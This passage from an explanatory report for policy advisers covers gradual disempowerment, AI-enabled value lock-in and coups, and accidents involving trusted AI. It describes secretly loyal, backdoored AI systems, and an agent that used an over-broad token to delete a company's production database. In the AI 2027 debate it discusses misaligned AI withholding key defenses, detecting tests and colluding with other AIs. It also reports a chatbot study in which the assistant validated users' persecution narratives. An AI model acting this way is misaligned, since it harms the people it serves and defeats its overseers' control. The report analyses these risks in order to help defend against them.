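
It is harder to say whether resistance would succeed, and much depends on when it happens. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Screenwriters could disrupt studios by stopping work in 2023, but a strike would hardly affect a studio whose scripts all came from AI. Protest can also work by making a country hard to govern, but an automated police force would weaken that pressure too. The forms of resistance Jedlička relies on are therefore strongest early, when people have lost little and may see little reason to protest. Voting remains effective for longer, as long as elected officials can still change what the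 AI systems do.

Jedlička's examples support the same conclusion. He notes that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also accepts that suppressing a revolt could set a society's path permanently, and that people could still lose control for good. He does not estimate how likely these outcomes are. His paper gives an adviser good reason to expect warnings and conflict, and a reason to use them while workers and voters still have something to withhold.

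Differences between countries could help too. A country that kept people in charge and remained prosperous would be an example for others. However, if it grew by 3% a year while others grew by 8%, as in the figures above, after fifty years it would be much richer than it is now but would matter much less in trade or war. If the gap were half a percentage point instead of five, a democracy might well accept it. Nobody yet knows how large the gap would be.

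### Could owners tell their AI to protect them?

Another objection is that some people would keep control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay from August 2025, accepts that states may lose interest in citizens whose work has no economic value. But it argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, it is hard to see how the leaders of powerful states and the top AI companies could lose power, since an owner who noticed a problem could order the AI to fix it. On this view, the danger is that a few people end up with power and might then rule indefinitely.

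The case of ordinary shareholders offers some support for this. Most know little about how their companies work, yet the companies usually pay them and broadly serve their interests. Owners with capable AI advisers might be better informed than shareholders are now.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, disagrees. In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that people could lose control even if every AI does exactly what it is told, mainly because of competition. If an owner tells her AI to protect her interests, and the best way to do that is to automate faster than her rivals, the AI will advise her to do so. Each owner gets good advice, but the combined result is one that none of them wanted. The owners could escape it only by agreeing to stop racing to automate, which one owner's AI cannot arrange alone.

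Owning property may not be enough to keep power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats kept much of their wealth, though, so the example fits relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment.

The objection is therefore partly right. If AI systems reliably follow instructions, the most powerful people are unlikely to lose everything without noticing, and they could use AI to forecast problems and bargain with each other. Some researchers go further and make the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that people with obedient AI could copy any strategy an uncontrolled AI might use. But most people do not own an AI company or run a state, and someone who lives on wages suffers a similar loss whether influence passes to machines or to the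 machines' owners. And if AI systems only appear to follow instructions, the owners are in the same position as Christiano's investors.

### How much people already delegate

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

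These figures show rapid delegation at one company, Anthropic, which sells the product and employs experts in using it, but they don't show that its staff have lost control. People supervise the work that Claude leads, and a programmer who decides what to build may delegate most of the typing without giving up much influence. Anthropic also used its own models to rate who led the work. The share of code that AI writes can overstate its effect on what reaches the public. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%.

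OpenAI reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its AI agents completed successfully still required a person to step in, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). A fall in that share could mean that the agents have improved or that people have become less careful, so a second measure is needed to tell which.

Surveys of other companies show slower change. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reported that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These surveys count a company as an adopter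 whether it uses AI to summarize meetings or to decide whom to hire, so they measure how widespread AI is but provide almost no information about whether people or AI systems make the decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues propose better measures, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. For politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of laws as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them.

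Some evidence on judgment comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an automated analysis of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, which the researchers did not read individually. The study looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, with value judgments that were not their own, or with actions that did not fit their values. In some conversations, the AI confirmed a user's story of persecution. In others, it called a partner or relative "toxic", or wrote romantic messages that the user seemed to send word for word. Some users later regretted sending such messages and said things like "it wasn't me".

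Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the risk of severely distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, or at most about 1,500 in the whole sample. But at a rate not far below that, a service handling 100 million conversations a day could have tens of thousands of such cases daily. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

Users also gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Companies use such ratings to train AI, so training could reward behavior that weakens people's judgment. Sharma and colleagues found that even a scoring model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score. The users' ratings fit the idea that people would choose to give up control, though some people may simply like being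 told what to do.

Moderate and severe cases became more common among user-rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues cannot say why. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because a chat rarely shows what the user did next. It covers only Anthropic's product. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their two co-authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. It would be good for independent researchers to repeat the study on other companies' products.

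Sharma and colleagues also warn against treating every lost skill as a loss of control. Few people can navigate by the stars now that they have GPS, but they still go where they want. A lost skill matters when people needed it to understand their situation or to act on their own values. For the benefits office, knowing how to judge whether a decision is fair matters more than knowing how to fill in the form.

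### Tests an adviser can apply

An adviser can start checking whether an institution is still in charge by looking at its override rate, the share of AI decisions that people change. In the benefits office, reviewers who check 1,680 random cases a day at a 1% error rate should change about 17. If they change only two, the AI may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading the cases. To find out, the adviser can add 50 cases with known mistakes without telling the reviewers. If they catch 45, the low override rate is good news, but if they catch only five, they are not providing real oversight. Similarly, a minister who has never rejected an AI adviser's recommendation should be able to explain what would lead to a rejection.

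Next, the adviser can ask whether the institution could go back to working without the AI. Reviewing a case takes five minutes, but deciding it from scratch might take half an hour. At 100,000 cases a day, the office would need more than 7,000 trained people to decide every case itself, and it has 20. But perhaps only 2% of cases are urgent, such as those where a family is about to lose its home. Handling those 2,000 cases by hand would take about 143 people, and the office could train that many from other departments. It could also switch the AI off for one day every few months to test the plan. A fall in the number of new people learning the job is an early warning, because a plan that depends on experienced staff fails once they retire.

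The distinction Sienicki and Sienicki draw between current influence and the ability to restore it matters in practice. An office that has delegated nearly everything but can still run without the AI has little influence over daily decisions and a realistic way to regain it. It may be better off than an office that reviews more cases but whose staff have forgotten how to decide them.

Finally, the adviser should ask who pays when somebody refuses to use AI. Suppose 2,000 claimants a day want a person to decide their case, and half an hour of a caseworker's time costs $20. If each claimant has to pay the $20 or wait six months, few will keep refusing AI, and the office will report that nearly everybody chooses it. If the office spreads the $40,000 over all 100,000 decisions, the human option costs 40 cents a decision. Kulveit and colleagues suggest something similar on a larger scale, taxing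 AI revenue and using part of it to pay for human participation in important sectors.

A company is in a harder position, because customers may leave if it charges more to keep people involved. A government can help by requiring all the company's domestic competitors to keep people involved too, but it cannot require this of competitors abroad. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limit AI's influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least say. The adviser should therefore work out what refusing would cost a claimant, a company and the country, and note which of these costs the government could cover from its own budget.

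## How strong defenses could make bad values permanent

People who have handed decisions to AI may still be able to take them back, but value lock-in removes that possibility for a whole society. Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, published *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman in 2023. It defines lock-in by what a very well-informed observer could predict. Before lock-in, as far as the observer can tell, powerful people or institutions might end up with many different values. Afterwards, the observer can predict that they will all hold values from a much smaller range and are very unlikely to adopt any others. Defeat by outsiders has ended some bad regimes, and strong defenses could make such defeats less likely.

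### What has ended regimes so far

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before other countries destroyed it. Outsiders can also weaken a regime without invading. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

Leaders also die, and their successors may want something else. Caplan considers this by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right if most dictators lose power in other ways, but the deaths of the few who rule for life bring the biggest changes.

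Other regimes fall because soldiers or officials change sides, or because a revolt succeeds despite their loyalty. Values also drift, often as technology changes. Farming brought people into larger groups, which favored hierarchy, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism.

AI could weaken most of these forces. An AI system that shares a regime's goals doesn't age, and its operators can keep copies in many places. If loyal AI systems do the work of soldiers, police and tax officials, a ruler no longer depends on people who might defect. A revolt would face AI soldiers and police that could outnumber the population.

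Storing the original values accurately is fairly easy. If each stored copy independently has a 1% chance of damage at a given point, a majority vote among three copies is wrong there about 0.03% of the time, and among five copies about 0.001%. Drift is harder to prevent, because an AI has to learn about a changing world, and learning could alter its values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a regime could restart an unchanged copy of the original AI to judge hard cases. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. A regime still worried about drift could ban philosophical inquiry, or even stop technological progress.

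All of this requires developers to make AI reliably pursue a chosen goal, which they cannot yet do. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about this step than about storing information, but they think a regime could get by with solving an easier version of the problem, because human-level AI would be enough and a regime without rivals could use slow, expensive methods. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, unless it met an alien civilization. They mostly argue about what is feasible and say much less about whether anybody would do it.

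### How a half-life of 14 years becomes 693

The hazard rate can show how much each cause matters. If a regime's hazard rate, its yearly chance of losing power, is a constant h, it survives t years with probability e^(−ht). It has an even chance of falling within about 0.693/h years, which is its half-life. The half-life is 14 years if h is 5% and 693 years if h is 0.1%.

The table divides the 5% among the five causes, using invented numbers. "Hardening" stops 90% of invasions and 50% of revolts. "Loyal AI" means that AI officials and soldiers keep carrying out the ruler's wishes even after the ruler dies.

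| Yearly chance that the regime ends through | Neither | Hardening only | Loyal AI only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death of the leader | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Defection of soldiers or officials | 2% | 2% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Invasion | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Revolt | 1% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Drift of values | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Total | 5% | 4.05% | 0.56% | 0.1% |
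| Half-life | 14 years | 17 years | 124 years | 693 years |

Hardening alone adds three years to this regime's half-life, because most of the danger to it comes from inside. Once loyal AI has removed most of that internal danger, invasion accounts for almost all of the danger that remains, and the same hardening multiplies the half-life by more than five. So a government that helps a dictatorship harden its networks and borders may do little harm at first but a great deal once the dictatorship has loyal AI. The table treats the causes as independent, which probably understates the effect of hardening alone, since a lost war often sets off a revolt or a mutiny.

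For a regime to have a half-life of a million years rather than 693, its yearly chance of ending would have to be about one in 1.4 million. But a regime does not need to reach that level at once. MacAskill imagines a world government that will very probably last ten years and uses that time to make another 20 years very likely, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If "very probably" means 95% for each period, the government has a 60% chance of lasting through ten periods, which add up to more than 10,000 years. Finnveden and colleagues make a similar point. A ruler who begins this way also doesn't have to decide at the start which values to make permanent.

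### What stronger defenses add

*AGI and Lock-in* mostly considers a single institution that already dominates the world and so has no military rival. Finnveden and colleagues consider the balance between offense and defense mainly when discussing alien civilizations. They write that each civilization's values can stay fixed within its own borders if nobody can threaten occupied territory, but they find the outcome hard to predict if invasion is possible.

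MacAskill argues that strong defenses could end conquest, historically a major source of political change, without any country ruling the others. The balance of power when conquest ended could then last. In the past, defenders' advantages were temporary because attackers eventually found ways past castles and trenches. MacAskill thinks this pattern could stop if society reaches technological maturity, the point at which people have invented every major technology. If defense is still easier than attack at that point, it will stay easier because there will be no major new weapons left to invent.

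His main example is space. He estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely. The first settlers would be the most powerful groups at the time under a rule of "finders keepers", or the richest if governments auctioned the systems.

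In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson disputes MacAskill's earlier account of lock-in. He has described a different future, in which space colonies vary and compete. If defense were easy, colonies could not conquer each other, but those most eager to expand would still claim more of the empty star systems. Their values would spread and would then be very hard to dislodge.

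Something similar could happen closer to Earth. In a podcast from Forethought, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss how SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They also consider the interceptors that the planned Golden Dome missile defense would put in orbit, and whether the US could use its lead to keep rivals out of space. An interceptor that can destroy a rising missile could presumably destroy a rising satellite launcher too, so the US could control who else reaches orbit while describing the system as purely defensive.

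### Do strong defenses favor rulers or dissenters?

A defense protects whoever is inside it. The filters and secure networks that keep a democracy running during an attack would do the same for a dictatorship, which would also have less to fear from sanctions, sabotage or an invading army.

*d/acc* offers a reply, since the defenses Buterin wants would spread power and so also protect people from their own government. A ruler cannot easily cut off a rebellious town that makes its own electricity, or withhold a vaccine that any clinic can produce. Encrypted messages let critics organize. In these cases the ruler's power comes from controlling supplies or information, so decentralized defenses weaken it.

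Defensive sensors can be used for surveillance. In the city Buterin imagines for 2042, thousands of people share readings from their air testers, including carbon dioxide levels, so that others can avoid risky rooms. Carbon dioxide also shows roughly how many people are in a room, so the raw readings could reveal a secret meeting. To prevent this, the devices use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, and differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to hide each person's contribution. These protections work as long as residents can choose which software their testers run. A government that controls the sale of testers could require a version that reports everything.

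Surveillance could also become cheap. In 2022, renting computing power that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's cost about $10 an hour, according to Finnveden and colleagues. Using that much to watch one person all year would have cost about $88,000. Computing prices have historically fallen by a factor of between six and 300 per decade. At the slowest rate, the yearly cost would be about $400 after thirty years, and at the fastest, it would be about $300 after ten. A dominant regime might not need to watch everybody. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be enough to control dangerous weapons and stop people from leaving its territory.

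It also matters who controls the defenses. Many secure devices accept only software that the manufacturer has approved with a secret digital key. This keeps criminals out, but whoever holds the key can change what the device does, and the device's owner may be unable to stop them. If a government can order the manufacturer to use the key, better security strengthens the government. Open designs and keys held by device owners would avoid this, though most people would probably find them less convenient.

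The dispute depends partly on which attacks are easy to defend against. Strong national defenses help dictators, while dissenters need protection from their own government. Many of the technologies in Buterin's program protect against distant threats, such as viruses, hackers and disinformation, but not against arrest by the police. Unless ordinary people own the defenses and can refuse changes to them, hardening will probably favor rulers, who can spend more on it and can decide who else may have it.

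Even defenses that ordinary people own can protect people who oppress others. In the United States, slavery ended after a war in which federal armies conquered the states that were fighting to keep it. If the South had been impossible to invade, its defenses would have protected slaveholders from the federal government and done nothing for the people they enslaved. A distant space settlement that kept slaves and could not be conquered would present the same problem, possibly for much longer.

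### Seizing power from inside

Defenses against outside attackers do not prevent a coup. Taking power has usually required many people's help. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. AI systems loyal to the plotters would not refuse, so a much smaller group could succeed.

*Here Are The Pathways* lists several routes to an AI-enabled coup, including open loyalty, better surveillance and AI that reliably serves bad values. Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar discuss another route, secret loyalty, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A secretly loyal system has a hidden goal of advancing one person or group. Suppose an army buys an AI system to plan its operations, and a few people at the developer have trained it to favor their chief executive. The system could work well for years because ordinary operations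 would give it no reason to act on the hidden goal. By the time a political crisis gave it a reason, the army might have no other way to plan its operations.

*Here Are The Pathways* suggests protecting the training process, preventing outsiders from poisoning the training data, and auditing models for secret loyalties. Protecting the training process would stop a spy or a single corrupt engineer. It would do much less against the head of the company, or a president who orders the military's AI systems to obey him personally, because the protected process would be used to carry out their orders. The auditors therefore need to be people whom that leader cannot dismiss. An army could also buy its AI systems from several independent developers, so that capturing one company would not be enough.

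MacAskill expects a coup of this kind to be an especially bad way to decide the future. People who become dictators are more likely than average to be cruel or manipulative, and a world dictator would never have to answer an opponent's argument. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he lists preventing democracies from becoming autocratic among the main ways to keep humanity's options open.

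### Lock-in that nobody intends

Values could also become fixed without a dictator. Chatbots learn from what people write, people learn from chatbots, and developers train new models on what those people write next. Qiu, He and colleagues argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that this loop could leave a population confidently holding false beliefs.

They begin with a mathematical model in which N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate some true quantity. Each receives new, imperfect evidence in every round. The AI also learns what the people believe, giving their stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and the people learn what the AI believes, giving it a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting someone else's belief as much as one's own. The people treat the AI as an independent source, although part of its belief came from them, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns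 their inflated confidence and returns it to them. Each trip around the loop multiplies the borrowed confidence by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this number is less than 1, the borrowed confidence fades and everyone eventually finds the truth. If it is more than 1, the borrowed confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only steadily, and the group settles on a false value. With 100 people, λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.09, the number is 0.9 and the group learns the truth. Raising λ₂ to 0.11 makes the number 1.1, and the group settles on a false value, as it did in all 15 of the researchers' simulated runs at that level.

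The model does not include security, but hardening might affect the loop through trust. If people trusted a chatbot a little more because they knew nobody could hack it, the loop could go from harmless to self-reinforcing. Other forces could prevent this. People may trust an AI less when it reflects the opinions of millions of strangers, and they can check facts elsewhere. AI can also learn from sources other than its users.

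Qiu and colleagues then used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, to simulate 100 people with opinions on four topics from an online debate forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", played by the same model, that had read and summarized everyone's opinions. Over 200 rounds, opinions on all four topics converged near one extreme. But the researchers told the simulated people to consult the authority and how much to trust it, and never gave them new evidence. The simulation illustrates the idea, but it is weak evidence of how real people would respond.

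The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. The researchers extracted the ideas in users' messages and sorted them into a tree, with related ideas on nearby branches. They measured how far apart the ideas were, concentrating on those about morality, politics or religion. Diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo, so support for the hypothesis is mixed.

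They also checked whether the trend in diversity turned downward when the site switched to a newer version of a model, since the newer version had probably learned from more recent users. On their main measure, it did at all three switches they could study. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed toward less diversity after a switch, but only two of those results were statistically significant.

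A new chatbot version differs from the old one in many other ways, such as how well it writes and what it refuses to discuss, so a change on the day of the switch can't show that the feedback loop was responsible. People might also bring a narrower set of topics to a chatbot while their beliefs stay as varied as before. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and want randomized trials, which companies with their own chatbots could run most easily. For now, this kind of lock-in seems plausible but has not yet been observed.

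### Telling stability from lock-in

A stable government can look like a permanent one for a long time. A regime with a 5% yearly chance of falling has an 8% chance of surviving fifty years, and one with a 0.1% yearly chance has a 95% chance. Surviving fifty years is therefore some evidence of lock-in, but that evidence comes too late to be useful. It is better to list the ways the regime could end and ask who could block each one. If the same person could block all of them, that is reason to worry even if the regime is only a year old.

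An adviser should ask whether people could still change the system if they wanted to, and also how they came to approve of it. The philosopher Toby Ord defines lock-in roughly in terms of the first question, as a state in which key features of civilization are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition, partly because people might create beings designed to dislike certain changes. MacAskill expects that after AGI, a dictator may not need a secret police, because the population will have been designed to approve of him. It is a bad sign if the government chooses what its citizens and their AI advisers will value, or if children never meet anyone who disagrees, and a good sign if people can leave and then write home.

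The adviser can run a drill for AI systems that have power over others. If the opposition won an election on Sunday, would the army's AI systems follow the new government as soon as it took office, and would they refuse orders from the old one if it would not leave? If the answer depends on a password that only the outgoing president knows, elections matter much less than they appear to. A country can practice the handover in advance, just as the benefits office can practice working without its AI.

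### When permanence might be good

Some values may deserve to last, since few people would want a future generation to be free to bring back slavery. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that basic human rights might be worth protecting for a very long time, and that some stability may be needed to stop worse values from becoming permanent. As a compromise, they describe an institution that resists every source of change except a few it endorses, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

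The strongest reason for caution is that earlier generations would have made the wrong values permanent. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have succeeded in making some liberal values last extremely long. But their Constitution also required states to return people who had escaped from slavery, and it forbade any amendment before 1808 to the clause that protected the import of enslaved people. Congress banned the imports as soon as that protection expired. If an incorruptible AI had enforced the founders' original intentions, Americans would have found it much harder to abolish slavery.

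A ban on slavery is safer to make permanent than most values, because it rules out one terrible practice and leaves nearly everything else open. But Finnveden and colleagues note that AI systems might turn out to matter morally, and a ban that covered only human beings would not protect them. A constitution could avoid this by making the ban almost impossible to narrow and fairly easy to extend. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as an extension, since a slave owner might claim that a new right to sell one's own freedom was one.

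## Accidents caused by trusted AI systems

Hospitals, banks and ministries depend on their AI systems to reliably do what they want, as would a dictator using AI to make his values permanent. When one of these institutions' systems fails, strong defenses may not help, because the system is already inside those defenses.

A secure network usually checks who sent a command and whether the sender has permission to give it. Suppose the AI that runs the air filters in Buterin's 2042 city orders a hospital's fans to stop. It has a valid password and permission to control the fans, so the command passes both checks. Stronger passwords and flawless software would enforce these checks more strictly, but the command would still pass. Engineers could add a check that rejects commands that don't make sense, but they would have to foresee which commands to reject.

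The AI might turn the fans off by mistake, or deliberately because it is misaligned. There is much more evidence about mistakes than about misalignment.

### Accidents without an enemy

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies have accidents because of how their parts fit together, even if every part is good and the staff are competent. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step sets off the next so quickly that nobody can intervene. If a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will eventually combine into a large one. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the design, even if they are rare.

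At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Another instrument misled them into thinking the reactor had too much water, and they cut back the emergency supply. Safety devices can also cause accidents. In 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a safety measure broke loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

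Perrow's critics point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run fast, complicated operations with few serious accidents. They credit constant training, backup staff and rules that let even junior people stop the work. His theory is also hard to test, because almost any accident in a complicated system seems to fit it. But the critics' safeguards depend on people having time to act, and automation can remove that time.

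On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, switched on new software. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed it on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using years earlier, and the new software reused the setting that had once turned that function on. When customer orders arrived, the eighth server kept buying and selling because it never registered that it had filled them. Engineers then removed the new software from the other seven servers, which made them run the old function too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to millions of trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

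The exchanges accepted the trades because Knight was entitled to make them. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but the emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. A limit on how much the system could trade without approval would have helped more than better security.

### AI agents with too much access

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports the founder's account. The agent, a coding tool called Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which took about nine seconds. The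 disruption lasted about 30 hours. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, some rental companies could not find records for customers who had come to pick up their cars.

Railway, which hosted the database, agrees on the main facts. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway offered tokens with narrower access. Anyone who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the older method the agent used deleted it immediately and made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway restored the data from separate copies it keeps elsewhere in case of hardware failure or a natural disaster.

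A token with narrower permissions, a delay or a request for confirmation could each have limited the damage. The founder also published the agent's explanation, in which it said it had guessed. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can give a plausible explanation of a mistake even when that explanation is wrong.

It can be hard to establish whether AI caused an accident. In December 2025, an interruption affected a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Decoder summarizes a Financial Times report in which a senior Amazon employee described at least two small outages after engineers let an AI agent work without intervention. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls, which it says could cause the same problem with any tool, and calls the claim of a second outage entirely false. Both accounts of the December interruption may be true, because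 an agent can do this kind of damage only if someone has given it access. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems.

Both accidents were small, and neither is much evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. But they show that an agent's access can matter more than its assignment. An adviser who considered only what the PocketOS agent was assigned to do would have judged it harmless.

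### When the defense causes the failure

Security work can itself cause accidents, with no attacker involved. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike's software had deep access to those machines because it was there to protect them.

A run of outages in November 2026 may have had a similar cause, though the evidence is weaker. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) summarizes Microsoft's preliminary findings. A defect in the company's network servers had gone unnoticed since July. A routine switch in its Teams service sent them extra traffic while about 14% of capacity was already out of use. As servers stopped responding, the network sent their traffic to the others and overloaded those too. At the worst point, more than 80%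 were unresponsive. Rerouting, which normally keeps a service running, spread the failure, much as Perrow would expect.

Microsoft said that neither an attack nor AI agents had caused the outage. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), the defect was in a network fix whose purpose Microsoft did not specify. The Federal Aviation Administration, which had to stop flights nationwide the next day, also found no evidence that AI was responsible.

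AI may still have contributed indirectly by finding so many flaws to fix. The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. One security executive told the newspaper that emergency patches often reach core systems within hours, without full testing. However, the engineer Liz Fong-Jones, quoted in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), considers these cascading failures a decades-old problem that has nothing to do with AI-written code. Walker also reports three major outages in the previous 30 days, fewer than the typical five.

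If rushed patching does cause outages, organizations could rush only the patches for vulnerabilities that attackers are likely to use, and test the rest properly. Attackers are known to have used 1,363 of the roughly 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, or about 1.4%. But organizations can't reliably predict which ones attackers will use, and attackers with better AI may use a larger share.

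### Who would build the defenses?

Unlike a system that makes a mistake, a misaligned system could choose when to act and avoid whatever would stop it. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes such a system. In the scenario's darker ending, a fictional company called OpenBrain wrongly believes it has aligned its most advanced AI, and the US government trusts that AI too. In 2030, the AI that by then controls the world kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases.

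Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) accepts most of the story for the sake of argument but disputes its ending. He objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though the scenario expects cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He suggests that better air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four, quick testing and quarantine by three, and stronger immune systems by one and a half, for a combined factor of 18. A measles case infects roughly 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity, so with these measures each case would infect about one person or fewer. The combined figure is optimistic because the measures overlap. For example, an office air filter gives no added protection against someone who is already quarantined at home.

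Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. If software developers had AI that was very good at finding bugs, they could fix their code before releasing it. Officials could use a slightly weaker AI, loyal to them, to resist a very persuasive one. He thinks that a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already held a powerful position, though he doesn't promise that people would win such a conflict cleanly.

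He sets three conditions. Local authorities must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of them. The AI must also be unable to disable everyone's defenses at once by hacking. Finally, it must be unable to convince people that they don't need defenses.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that good preparation could defeat any particular takeover plan if a rival company had an aligned AI to do the preparing. He expects the leading companies to have absorbed or beaten their rivals by then, so the misaligned AIs would develop nearly all new technology. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski makes the same objection in the discussion, arguing that if one defense stood in the way of a takeover, the AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version.

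Tom Davidson replies that the company might notice. Its staff could separately ask the AI and human experts for the 50 most promising defenses. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train the AI not to hold back. Davidson admits that a company probably wouldn't go to this much trouble, and that it is unclear how much the exercise would help.

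Kokotajlo doubts that people would agree on what it meant if an AI neglected important defensive work. He compares this to OpenAI, which he thinks would work harder on improving its corporate governance if its leaders really cared about preventing concentrated power. Few people treat the lack of that effort as proof of bad intentions, because people don't agree that OpenAI should obviously be making it. An AI could likewise fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect the few that mattered.

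Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that its AI is sabotaging its defenses, and it checks whether the AI suggests its experts' best ideas. In this hypothetical case, an honest AI would overlook one in five of those ideas, while a saboteur would always leave out the ones that could stop it. After one omission, the probability of sabotage rises to 21%, so the AI is still probably honest. After two, it is 57%, and after three, 87%. Repeated checks can therefore expose a saboteur, but it may need to leave out only one idea to succeed. The checks also work only if the experts can think of the crucial defense themselves, which becomes less likely as AI moves further ahead of them.

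Training the AI not to hold back could also teach it to hide the behavior better. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

The participants also disagree about whether a second company could help. Davidson thinks a careful company six months behind the leader would be close enough, because both rolling out large physical defenses and an AI takeover would take years. Kokotajlo fears that six months is too long. Lukas Finnveden thinks even several misaligned AIs might not check each other, because they could cooperate against people and divide the gains. Davidson answers that one of them might do better by reporting the others for a reward.

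Much of the dispute depends on whether the company still distrusts its AI. Finnveden argues that pressure from all of OpenBrain's staff would have a substantial effect, and Kokotajlo concedes that this would differ from the situation he imagined. A government therefore has a good reason to build defenses early, while people can still design and test them without relying on the most advanced AI. In 2030, filters that engineers understood and installed in 2027 would be harder to sabotage than filters that an AI designed in 2030, but the AI might still control the software that runs the older filters.

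### Agents that harmed outsiders in 2026

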